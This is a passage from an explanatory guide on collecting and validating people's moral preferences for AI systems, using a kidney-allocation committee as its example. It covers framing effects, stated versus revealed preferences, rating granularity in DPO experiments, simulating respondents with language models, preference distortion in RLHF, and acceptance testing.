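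A difference between groups also shows only the minimum share of people who would change their answers. If a new order would move 30% of people one way and 8% the other, the groups would differ by 22 points, even though 38% of people would change their answers. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparisons between groups cannot accurately measure the extent of framing effects. They tested four types of framing by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

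Some people change their answers when asked the same question twice, even if the wording stays the same. To separate these changes from the effect of rewording, a developer can repeat some questions in the original wording and others in a new one. If 24% of answers change in the first set and 35% in the second, the new wording accounts for the extra 11 points.

A real survey has several arbitrary features, such as its wording, the order of the cases and the labels on the buttons. If each of three features had a 20% chance of determining an answer, independently of the others, only 51% of answers would be unaffected by all three. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on how such effects combine. It was also unclear whether a 20% effect means that a fifth of people are always swayed or that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time. If a fifth of people are always swayed, a developer who builds a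 model of each person would get some models badly wrong, while the rest would be unaffected.

People's verdicts may stay the same while the strength of those verdicts changes. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that this is a problem in its own right, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings illustrate it. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they saw that case first and 4.2 when they saw it second. A system that treated these ratings as exact measurements would mistake the effect of question order for a one-point moral difference.

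### When a language model answers the questions

Language models also show framing effects, which matter when a developer uses a model to interview people, apply their principles or stand in for survey respondents. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to realistic dilemmas with people's. In the first study, which used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, the models had a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing rather than acting (omission bias). They were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

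In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also found that the models, apart from GPT-4o, tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not show. The phrasing could therefore change the decision even when the physical action was the same. A model with this bias might say no when asked whether the hospital should move a parent up the waiting list, and no again when asked whether it should leave the parent where they are. Yet the model could give the same answer every time the developer repeated either question word for word.

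The labels on the options can also affect answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld, because the presentation of the options had biased the results.

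GPT-4o is now several generations old, so a developer should measure these biases again on the model it will use. This is much easier than retesting people, who get tired and remember their answers. For each case, the developer can reverse the yes-or-no question, swap the order of the options, and change their labels. If the verdict changes, the model should not decide the case on its own, and the developer can take the case back to the committee member.

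## Checking answers against what people do

A person can give the same answer in every session and under every wording, and still act differently when the decision is real. A developer may therefore want to compare the committee member's stated preferences (what she says she would choose or approve) with her revealed preferences (what her actual choices imply).

People's answers can differ from their actions for several reasons. They can promise to give up money without losing any. They may want to look good to the researcher, or to themselves. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, suggest that people who consider a situation calmly mispredict how they would choose when emotions are high. A real situation also contains faces, deadlines and sensations that a written question leaves out. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*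 adds that intentions may predict behaviour better when little is at risk, so answers to a survey about kidneys may predict it less well.

Sometimes people's answers differ from what they do because of the question they were asked. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people read dilemmas and answered either "Is it acceptable to…" or "Would you do…". Their closeness to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they found acceptable. A committee member might honestly say that favouring her sister is wrong and that she would do it anyway, but only the first answer is a judgment about what is right.

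### Money against another person's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and told them that a stranger in a nearby room would receive a series of painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could pay part of £1 to weaken the shock or the full £1 to cancel it. Participants could keep the rest, which a random draw would multiply by up to ten. They had met the stranger and felt a mild shock themselves, and after each choice they watched a video of the stranger's hand. In fact, the stranger was working with the researchers, and the videos were pre-recorded.

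Participants kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people, who read a short description of the same situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% expected the opposite, that participants would do less harm when the shocks were real.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of making the choice real, because the two groups could also answer in different ways. The written version asked only whether people would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, while in the real task someone could pay, say, 40p a round to make the shock weaker. The average and spread that FeldmanHall and colleagues report for the written version are exactly what would result if two of the 26 people kept all £20 and the rest kept nothing. People also sound less generous when a hypothetical question is more specific. *Prosocial Behavior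 Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* describes an online task in which people chose between particular amounts of imaginary money and shocks. They took the more painful, better-paid option in 54% of the choices that affected someone else.

FeldmanHall's team then tested three fuller versions, all with imaginary money and shocks. The first was a longer description. In the second, people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, they also met the stranger and felt the sample shock. People kept more money with each version, and in the third they kept about as much as in the real task. But with only 15 people in that group and 20 in the real one, a difference of £3 could easily have gone unnoticed.

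The last step is the most informative because the way of answering stayed the same. Meeting the stranger and feeling a shock made people keep more of the money. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that a sparse description leaves people to rely on the most obvious moral rule, which is not to hurt anyone, while a fuller one makes other motives more prominent. Alternatively, people may have learned how mild the sample shock was, since participants in the real task rated it about 3 out of 10 for pain. In that case, the fuller version changed their beliefs about the facts rather than their principles. A developer could do something similar for the kidney survey by describing a year on dialysis before asking how much a year of waiting should count. The description would have to be accurate, unlike the sample shock, which was weaker than those the stranger could receive.

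### Shocks for mice and for people

The committee member gains nothing from either patient, so her choice is closer to a dilemma with no money at stake. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, set up such a dilemma in a laboratory. Each of 192 students saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. In fact, no mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same choice.

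In the laboratory, 16% of students let the shock go to the five mice, compared with 34% when the choice was hypothetical. People therefore chose less total harm in the laboratory than their hypothetical answers suggested, but in the money experiment they chose more. A developer can't correct hypothetical answers by making the same adjustment to all of them.

The students had also judged ten standard moral dilemmas. Those who were more willing to sacrifice one to save many in these dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button, but not significantly more likely to press it in the laboratory. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has little value for predicting behaviour.

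That conclusion was too strong. A higher score on the dilemmas multiplied the odds of choosing the button by 2.14 on paper and by 1.35 in the laboratory. The reported test results imply a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the laboratory figure, so the true effect may have been the same in both groups. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), the researchers accept their critics' point that the difference between the groups was not significant and that the study was too small to test it properly. Timing may also have contributed to the difference. The paper group answered the mouse question straight after the ten dilemmas, while the laboratory group came back one to two weeks later, when some of them might have judged the dilemmas differently.

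Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, dispute the usual reading of the difference between 16% and 34%. They argue that students may just have been more willing to act in the laboratory, without switching from one kind of moral reasoning to another. A developer could test this by adding cases in which pressing the button does more harm than leaving it alone. If people press more often in the laboratory in those cases too, the difference has little to do with how much they value each mouse.

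Virtual reality can add detail without putting anyone at risk. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews experiments with the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one man to his death would save five people. In one experiment, 70% of people pushed him in virtual reality, but only 20% favoured doing so in a survey. In another, the figures were 54% and 41%. Real consequences cannot explain these gaps, because nobody could get hurt. However, people in virtual reality had to act, while people in the survey had to judge, so the added detail may not explain all of the difference either.

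In a later experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 people decided whether to let two human volunteers receive a real, painful shock or give it to a third. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict behaviour moderately well, although Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest".

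The participants then faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched, mainly to share the pain more evenly. Many were following a consistent rule about fairness over time. Records of behaviour that leave out what happened before each choice can obscure such a priority as easily as comparisons of single cases do.

Hypothetical answers can predict behaviour years later. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) found 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier and gave them new ones in which the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had always chosen to minimise deaths were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses every time. When Dickinson counted only the dilemmas with bonuses on both tracks, which most resemble choosing between two patients, the difference was 7 points and not clearly distinguishable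 from chance.

### Votes on Swiss citizenship

A developer who wants to fit weights needs to know whether the weights from a survey match those behind real decisions. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared the two in Switzerland, where some municipalities held referendums until 2003 on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's characteristics, such as country of origin, education and language skills. The researchers estimated how each characteristic had affected the votes, then asked a representative sample of the same population about invented applicants with the same characteristics.

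The study compared five designs. Some respondents read about the applicants in a short text, while others saw a table of characteristics (a conjoint design). The applicants appeared singly or in pairs, and one of the paired designs made respondents choose between the two. Tables that showed two applicants side by side without forcing a choice matched the real votes most closely. On average, the effects of the characteristics in this design were within two percentage points of their effects on the real votes.

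This is good evidence for showing options together. It is also somewhat surprising, because the real ballots asked voters to accept or reject each applicant separately, so the survey that showed single applicants was closer to the real task but worked less well. Perhaps people read two profiles more carefully than one. A table with many characteristics may also make it easier to reject someone because of nationality without admitting it.

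The comparison covered the effects of characteristics, not the overall level of support. People could be more generous in a survey than when voting and still give language skills the same weight relative to education. A system that only ranks patients needs only the relative weights, but one that decides whether a patient should join the waiting list also needs to get the overall level right.

A close match shows that the survey measured what influenced the voters, but not that those influences were fair. In an earlier study, *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), Hainmueller and Hangartner found that country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic, including language skills. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from richer countries in northern and western Europe. Switzerland's highest court ruled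 against ballots on citizenship applications in 2003. A system trained on the most accurate survey would have reproduced this discrimination. If respondents had said that origin should not count, their answers would have matched the votes less closely but might have been a better guide to what a fair system should do.

The municipalities' apparent values also depended on who made the decision. Hainmueller and Hangartner later reported in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019) that naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once elected politicians decided instead of voters. The politicians had to justify a rejection, and a court could review it. A developer who learned from the voters' decisions would have got quite different results from one who learned from the politicians' decisions in the same town.

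### A feed ranked by what users say they want

When social media companies rank posts, they also have to choose between relying on what users do and what they say. Most rely heavily on engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and shares. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the results of this approach on Twitter in February 2023. They asked 806 users about the top posts Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and the most recent posts from accounts they followed.

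Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of the chronological feed's. The algorithm's political posts also left users feeling worse about the other side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts. Ranking by engagement therefore worked reasonably well in general but failed on the posts where moral and political feelings were strongest.

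The researchers then reranked the posts using each user's answers about whether they wanted to see such posts. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it also showed users fewer posts from the other political side, which could reinforce echo chambers.

Answers about single posts could not have revealed this drawback, so a developer would also have to ask users about a whole feed. Milli and colleagues built the new feed from posts users had already rated, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be happier with it after a month, or whether they would use Twitter less.

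### Whether conduct or statements should govern

The case for following what people do is that they reveal how much they value something when they have to make a sacrifice for it. In the shock experiment, participants were far less generous once the money was real. If a developer accepts this argument, more detailed records of behaviour are nearly always useful, because each choice adds information about what people will give up.

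However, a system that allocates kidneys has no money of its own at stake. If people think it is wrong to let a stranger suffer for money but sometimes do it anyway, a system that copies their conduct will reproduce their weakness without having their temptation. This is the main argument for following what people say rather than what they do. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, add that few of us ever face a trolley dilemma, but we do judge those who do. Hypothetical answers show how we make those judgments, and the public will judge a hospital's system in the same way.

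Statements have the opposite weakness, because people can endorse a principle without expecting to make the sacrifices it requires. For example, people approved of impartial self-driving cars but would rather not buy one. Behaviour is a better guide to whether anyone will buy such a car, even if statements are a better guide to how it should behave. If statements take priority when the two conflict, detailed records of behaviour are mainly useful for finding discrepancies to ask people about.

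Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that developers often predict behaviour when they want to know about a mental state that caused it. They imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. If she finishes a bag of crisps whenever she sees one, the pantry will keep buying crisps, even if she would prefer not to have them in the house. The paper describes the same problem with experts' decisions. An algorithm trained on radiologists' immediate diagnoses will also learn the mistakes they make when tired, although the hospital wants the diagnoses they would make on reflection.

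To work backwards from behaviour to what someone values, the developer needs a theory of error, which is an account of how and when behaviour departs from those values. Suppose two users each click on 60% of the angry posts they see. Ana values 60% of the posts and clicks only on those. Ben values 20% of them, but half the time he clicks on impulse, whatever the post:

Ben's clicks = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 100% = 60%

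Ten thousand clicks each from Ana and Ben would give two very precise estimates of 60% but would not show that they differ. A short delay before each post opens would be more useful. If the delay reduces how often Ben clicks on impulse from half the time to a tenth of the time, he will click on 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 100% = 28% of the posts, while Ana will still click on 60%.

Measuring behaviour more finely is therefore useful when it helps separate the possible causes of that behaviour. For past kidney decisions, it would help to know how late in a shift each one came, how long it took, what information the doctors had, and whether they later regretted it. Without those details, a thousand more decisions might only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture of judgment and fatigue.

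This seems the most convincing position, but under it a developer could dismiss any behaviour it dislikes as impulse, or any inconvenient statement as an attempt to look good. The theory of error should therefore be testable. If the delay doesn't change Ben's clicks, for example, the developer should doubt that they were impulsive.

For moral preferences, well-informed statements are a better starting point than conduct, because the developer wants to know what people think is right. Conduct can show where to ask again. Suppose the committee member says that drinking should not count against a patient, but she has repeatedly voted against drinkers in real meetings. The developer can show her the pattern and ask about it. She may reply that those patients had also missed appointments, in which case the survey left out something she cares about. Or she may say that the pattern was wrong, as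 many Moral Machine visitors seemed to do when they moved their sliders for social status to equal treatment. In that case, the system should follow her statement, and the developer should not train it on her past votes without correcting them.

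## Testing how the level of detail changes the system's behaviour

Even after a developer has collected detailed answers, checked them, and asked people about the doubtful ones, the finer details may make no difference to the finished system. The developer can test this directly by training copies of the same model on the same answers, recorded at different levels of detail, and comparing how the resulting systems behave.

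### The same ratings at five, three and two levels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closest to this experiment. They showed 1,095 people in the United States and Germany a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety filter, so some responses were offensive. Each person rated five responses, partly by saying how much they agreed that each one was toxic, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

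The researchers then made two coarser copies of the toxicity ratings. In one, they merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", which left three levels. In the other, they also dropped the neutral answers, which left two. They fine-tuned seven small language models on each copy using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' new responses from 0 to 1.

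| Levels in the ratings | Average change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.242 |
| 3 | −0.225 |
| 2 | −0.198 |

Five levels reduced toxicity by 22% more than two levels did, although two levels gave about four-fifths of the benefit of five. The advantage of five levels over three is doubtful because the paper reports almost the same p-value for that comparison (0.0140) as for five against two (0.0141), even though the difference between five and three is less than half as large.

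The extended version of the paper (2025) acknowledges that the researchers converted five-point ratings to two levels, which may not preserve what people meant. Nobody in the experiment answered a real two-level question, which would have made people who chose "neutral" take a side. The conversion dropped their neutral answers instead. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by discarding detail after collecting it, which may differ from what is lost by asking a coarser question.

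The coarser copies probably also gave the models fewer training pairs. DPO needs a better and a worse response, so it can't use two responses with the same rating. If all five answers were equally common, two ratings picked at random would differ 80% of the time on the five-point scale and 64% on the three-point scale. In the two-level copy, only 32% of the original pairs would be usable, because a pair is lost if either rating is neutral or both fall on the same side. Ali and colleagues kept all the ratings that each scale allowed, so the five-level models may have done better just because they had more pairs. Cutting every copy to the same number of pairs would show whether the extra levels themselves helped.

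The scoring is another weak point. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses, and their agreement with it averaged 85%. With so few responses, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Even a perfect toxicity score would not show which model followed its raters most closely. Men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so a model that follows men's ratings closely should produce somewhat more toxic text. Models trained on women's ratings did produce slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's (by 0.035). To measure how closely each model follows its raters, a developer should keep some of each group's ratings out of training and test which model predicts them best.

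The researchers used different levels of detail for different purposes. They merged the five levels into three when estimating how ratings varied between demographic groups, because more answers in each category made the statistical model more stable.

### Keeping every rating or taking a vote

About three people rated each response, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues tried five ways of handling the disagreement, all with the five-point scale.

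| What the models learned from | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, but there may be a simpler explanation. Averaging (the second row of the table) did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also hides disagreement and leaves one label per response, as majority vote does. So neither preserving disagreement nor the number of labels can explain the gap between averaging and majority vote.

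Majority vote may have done badly because there was seldom a majority. Three people using a five-point scale will often give three different answers, and breaking the tie at random then amounts to asking one person. Majority vote and a single rater did produce similar results. Requiring full agreement did worst, perhaps because it discarded about 85% of the responses.

The experiment gives good evidence for using all the answers, but much less for preserving the disagreement among raters. Averaging works for toxicity because raters mostly agree on which direction is worse. It would work less well for a kidney committee split into two opposing camps over how to weigh patients' dependents.

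### Predicting one person's answers

A developer can test whether detail captures a particular person by giving a model some of that person's answers and measuring how well it predicts the rest. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, using the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, ethics and other topics. They turned the answers of about 93,000 people into statements at two levels of detail. The finer statements kept the degree, as in "I feel very secure these days", while the coarser ones kept only the side the person took.

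The models had to pick a person's statement on questions they had not seen that person answer. The table gives the share they got right for 800 people.

| What the prediction used | Side taken | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| A random guess | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, with no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, with demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
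| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| A small model trained on other people's answers, with 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

With 50 statements, GPT-4o predicted people's sides about as well as it did with demographics alone (60.6% against 60.3%). It predicted exact answers better with demographics alone than with 200 statements. The last row shows that the statements contained plenty of information, but GPT-4o used it so poorly that it would have done better by always giving the most common answer. These results are therefore not a good reason to avoid collecting detailed records.

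How much the statements helped also depended on the topic. On ethical values and norms, 200 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.5% to 77.8%, but on economic values they made no difference.

Jiang and colleagues also compared small models trained to predict only one kind of statement. A model trained on the coarse statements predicted sides well (73.6%) but exact answers badly (44.1%). A model trained on the fine statements predicted exact answers much better (59.9%) and sides almost as well (73.3%). This is a good reason to record answers finely when it takes little extra effort, because a developer can merge levels later but can't recover unrecorded detail.

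However, the survey asked people only once, so some of the detail that no model could predict may be detail that people would not repeat. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, dealt with this by surveying people twice. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate each person, without showing it the answers it has to predict.

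| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by self-agreement | Progress from the most common answer to self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it gives the most common answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
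| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Researchers often quote the third column. The original version of the study is well known for reporting that simulated people were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves, a figure that *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats. The last column is more informative, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75 in the third. Using demographics barely improves on that baseline, while using an interview closes half the gap between it and the person's own consistency.

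An interview much shorter than two hours may be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, which keeps about three-quarters of the gain over demographics. A bullet-point summary of the full interview reached 68.7%, so most of the benefit comes from what people said rather than how they said it. However, a real 24-minute interview might cover fewer topics than a random fifth of a two-hour one.

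None of this detail helped to predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and the survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people made the choices again, their answers differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated people stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most. So if a system's decisions depend on how people behave, longer interviews are a poor substitute for observing some of that behaviour.

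### Predicting a group

A developer who needs only group averages needs far less detail. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicted survey answers without interviews or any individual's records. On held-out questions from surveys like those used in training, its predictions were off by about 4.5%, meaning that this share of a group's answers would have had to change to match the real ones. A statistical model based on demographics was off by 5.1%, and using the national figure for every group was off by 5.6%. The improvements are useful but small, and on new questions the method did worse than Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, two general-purpose models.

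Simulated groups can still be misleading in other ways. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 among people simulated from demographics and 0.38 among those simulated from interviews and survey answers. The simulations also exaggerated the effects in five psychology experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographics and 4.9 with interviews and survey answers. A developer who replaced a public survey with simulated respondents would see sharper political divisions than exist, and would probably overestimate how much a change of wording matters.

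### When the options leave the difference out

People cannot express a preference in their answers if none of the options reflects it, however fine the scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in the data developers use to train chatbots, where people choose between a few responses that language models have written. Some users who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, even a thousand comparisons will show only which secular reply people prefer, not whether they would have preferred a religious one.

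The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The researchers had edited three of the responses to differ on one dimension of values, with one at each end and one balanced. The fourth was a language model's ordinary reply. The analysis focused mainly on two dimensions, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

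In every country, people's choices spread across all four combinations of these values. Twenty-one language models answered the same prompts, and their English responses were almost always secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

Some of the spread among people is probably noise. Each participant saw 20 prompts, which leaves about seven for each of the two dimensions if they were evenly represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random among the edited responses would typically end up 0.15 away from the middle. The models' scores contain less of this noise because each model answered every prompt. The main analysis also left out choices of the ordinary reply, which may have shown that some people were content with what models already write. But noise can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

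The sets of options provide more direct evidence. When a model wrote four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably raise these shares. Asking one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised them to 60% and 53%. Models trained on choices from these more varied sets learned to express each of the four values better than models trained on ordinary responses, even when the ordinary responses came from 21 different models.

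Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect and publish Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons. People explained their choices in words for 44% of the comparisons, so the dataset includes many of the reasons that comparisons usually leave out.

If both patients in every pair in a kidney survey have waited equally long, the answers won't show how much waiting time matters to people. The developer should therefore include pairs that differ on each distinction the system needs. Pairs chosen to differ in one respect may also draw extra attention to it. Including some pairs from the real waiting list would show whether the fitted weights also work for those patients.

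### When comparisons hide strength of feeling

Comparisons can lose information even if the options are varied and everyone answers sincerely. Suppose a hospital asks 100 patients to compare two policies. Policy A gives 20 hard-to-match patients a chance of a kidney, which is worth 10 points to each. Policy B is slightly more convenient for the other 80, which is worth 1 point to each. Neither group gains anything from the other policy. The average benefit is 2.0 points under A, two and a half times the 0.8 points under B.

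Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 20 patients choose A almost every time. The other 80 choose B only 73% of the time, because they prefer it by just one point. A therefore gets about 41.5% of the answers, and a system that follows these answers adopts B. The table shows what happens if A matters less to the 20 patients.

| Value of A to each of the 20 patients | Average benefit of A | Average benefit of B | Share of answers for A |
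|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2.0 | 0.8 | 41.5% |
| 5 points | 1.0 | 0.8 | 41.4% |
| 3 points | 0.6 | 0.8 | 40.6% |

A is much better in the first row and worse in the last, yet the answers differ by less than one percentage point. Once people feel strongly enough to choose the same option nearly every time, their choices can't show that they feel even more strongly.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. When each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below about half the largest difference any person can feel between two options. If that difference is 10 points, the limit is about 5. Surveying more people does not lower the limit.

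Standard RLHF cannot guarantee even this limit. It fits one set of scores to everyone's comparisons, as if they all came from a single "mythical user". If the largest difference is 10 points and the developer lets training change the model freely, its distortion can exceed 5 but cannot exceed 25.

Developers usually don't allow that. They keep the trained model close to the original, and the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with the largest difference. For example, suppose most comparisons pit responses A and B against a popular response C, which the original model almost never writes. The scores will then mainly reflect how often A and B beat C. B can beat C more often than A does because a tiny group loves B, even though people on average get far more from A. Since training can't make C common, the model ends up producing B rather than A.

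An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does reach the limit. It trains a model whose responses are preferred at least as often as those of any rival model, so the method doesn't need to give each response a single score. It would still choose policy B in the hospital example, because B wins the only comparison.

Better data can help more than a better method. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to collect such data, including two comparisons per person, choices of the best of three options, and records of how long people take to answer. A second comparison can show whether an even split in answers comes from indifference or from two firm camps, because indifferent people will often change their answers when asked the same question again. This works only if the developer records which answers came from the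 same person and the training method uses that information. Gölz and colleagues show that the usual methods, including RLHF and Nash learning, gain no better guarantee from extra comparisons.

A rating scale would also record how strongly people feel, but only if everyone uses the scale the same way. The developer has to compare benefits between people for this calculation, which is difficult whatever the format.

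Whether strength of feeling should count is also a moral question. It clearly should when people report how much a policy would help or harm them, as the hard-to-match patients do. It is less clear when they judge what is right for others. A committee member should not get extra votes because she is passionately opposed to giving kidneys to drinkers. A developer could avoid some of this confusion by asking respondents separately how a policy would affect them and whether they think it is right.

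### An acceptance test

Before using a system built on people's answers, a developer can test whether the extra detail was worth collecting. The test should use new cases that reflect the decisions the system will face, in similar proportions. The developer should set these cases aside before fitting anything, and ask people about some of them again two weeks later to measure how often they give the same answer.

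Suppose the system matches the committee member's answers on 72% of new pairs, and she gives the same answer 80% of the time when shown a pair again. The ratio is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, which is a fairer measure of the system than the raw 72% because it partly corrects for her inconsistency.

The ratio should be reported alongside a simple baseline. If a rule that always chooses the patient who gains more years would match 68% of her answers, the fitted system has closed only a third of the gap between that rule's accuracy and her own consistency.

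A system can sometimes match her answers more often than she matches them herself. If she wavers equally on every pair, matching herself 80% of the time means she gives her usual answer about 89% of the time. A system that always gave her usual answer would then be right about 89% of the time, and 72% is only 0.81 of that. If she is certain about 60% of the pairs and chooses at random for the rest, no system can average better than 80%, and the original 0.90 is correct. Asking about a few pairs more than twice would help show which description fits her better.

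Self-agreement can also differ between groups. When Park and colleagues used both the interview and the survey answers, their predictions were 5.2 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. Self-agreement differed between the groups by the same amount, so the accuracy gap alone is weak evidence that the simulations treated any of them unfairly. The developer should therefore calculate the ratio for each group separately.

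#### The same answers at several resolutions

If the committee member has said which patient she prefers and whether strongly or slightly, or that she cannot decide, the developer can fit one version of the system to all five levels. A second version can use three levels, and a third only which patient she preferred. The developer should train each version on the same number of answers to avoid the problem in the toxicity experiment. The developer could also ask some respondents the coarse question directly, because their answers may differ from those produced by merging detailed answers afterwards.

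The versions will probably agree on most new cases, and those cases can't show which is better. If two versions differ on only ten pairs out of 100, the finer one might match her answer on seven of them. But ten coin tosses give at least seven heads about 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence. The developer can run both versions on thousands of pairs and ask her only about pairs on which they differ. If the finer version still does no better after about 50 of these, the coarser one is good enough for her.

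#### Worst cases

The developer should separately test rare cases with high stakes, including cases near a prohibition, unusual patients, and pairs in which a wrong choice would lose many years of life. Even if the system makes no mistakes in 60 such cases, its true error rate could be as high as 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 cases.

If a rule is precise, the developer can automatically check whether the system follows it. For example, to test whether race affects the outcome, software can change the patient's recorded race, and details that might reveal it, in thousands of cases and leave everything else the same. Any change in the decision needs an explanation.

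#### The person's own verdict

Finally, the committee member should judge the system herself. The developer can show her what two versions would do in single cases and across the whole waiting list, without saying which version is which. She should see the results for the whole list because her judgments of single cases may not reveal her priorities for the policy as a whole.

One of the versions she sees should be a decoy fitted to another member's answers. As with the value cards described earlier, people may approve of a description only because it is too vague to reject. If she likes the decoy as much as the version fitted to her own answers, her approval is not evidence that the system has captured anything particular to her.
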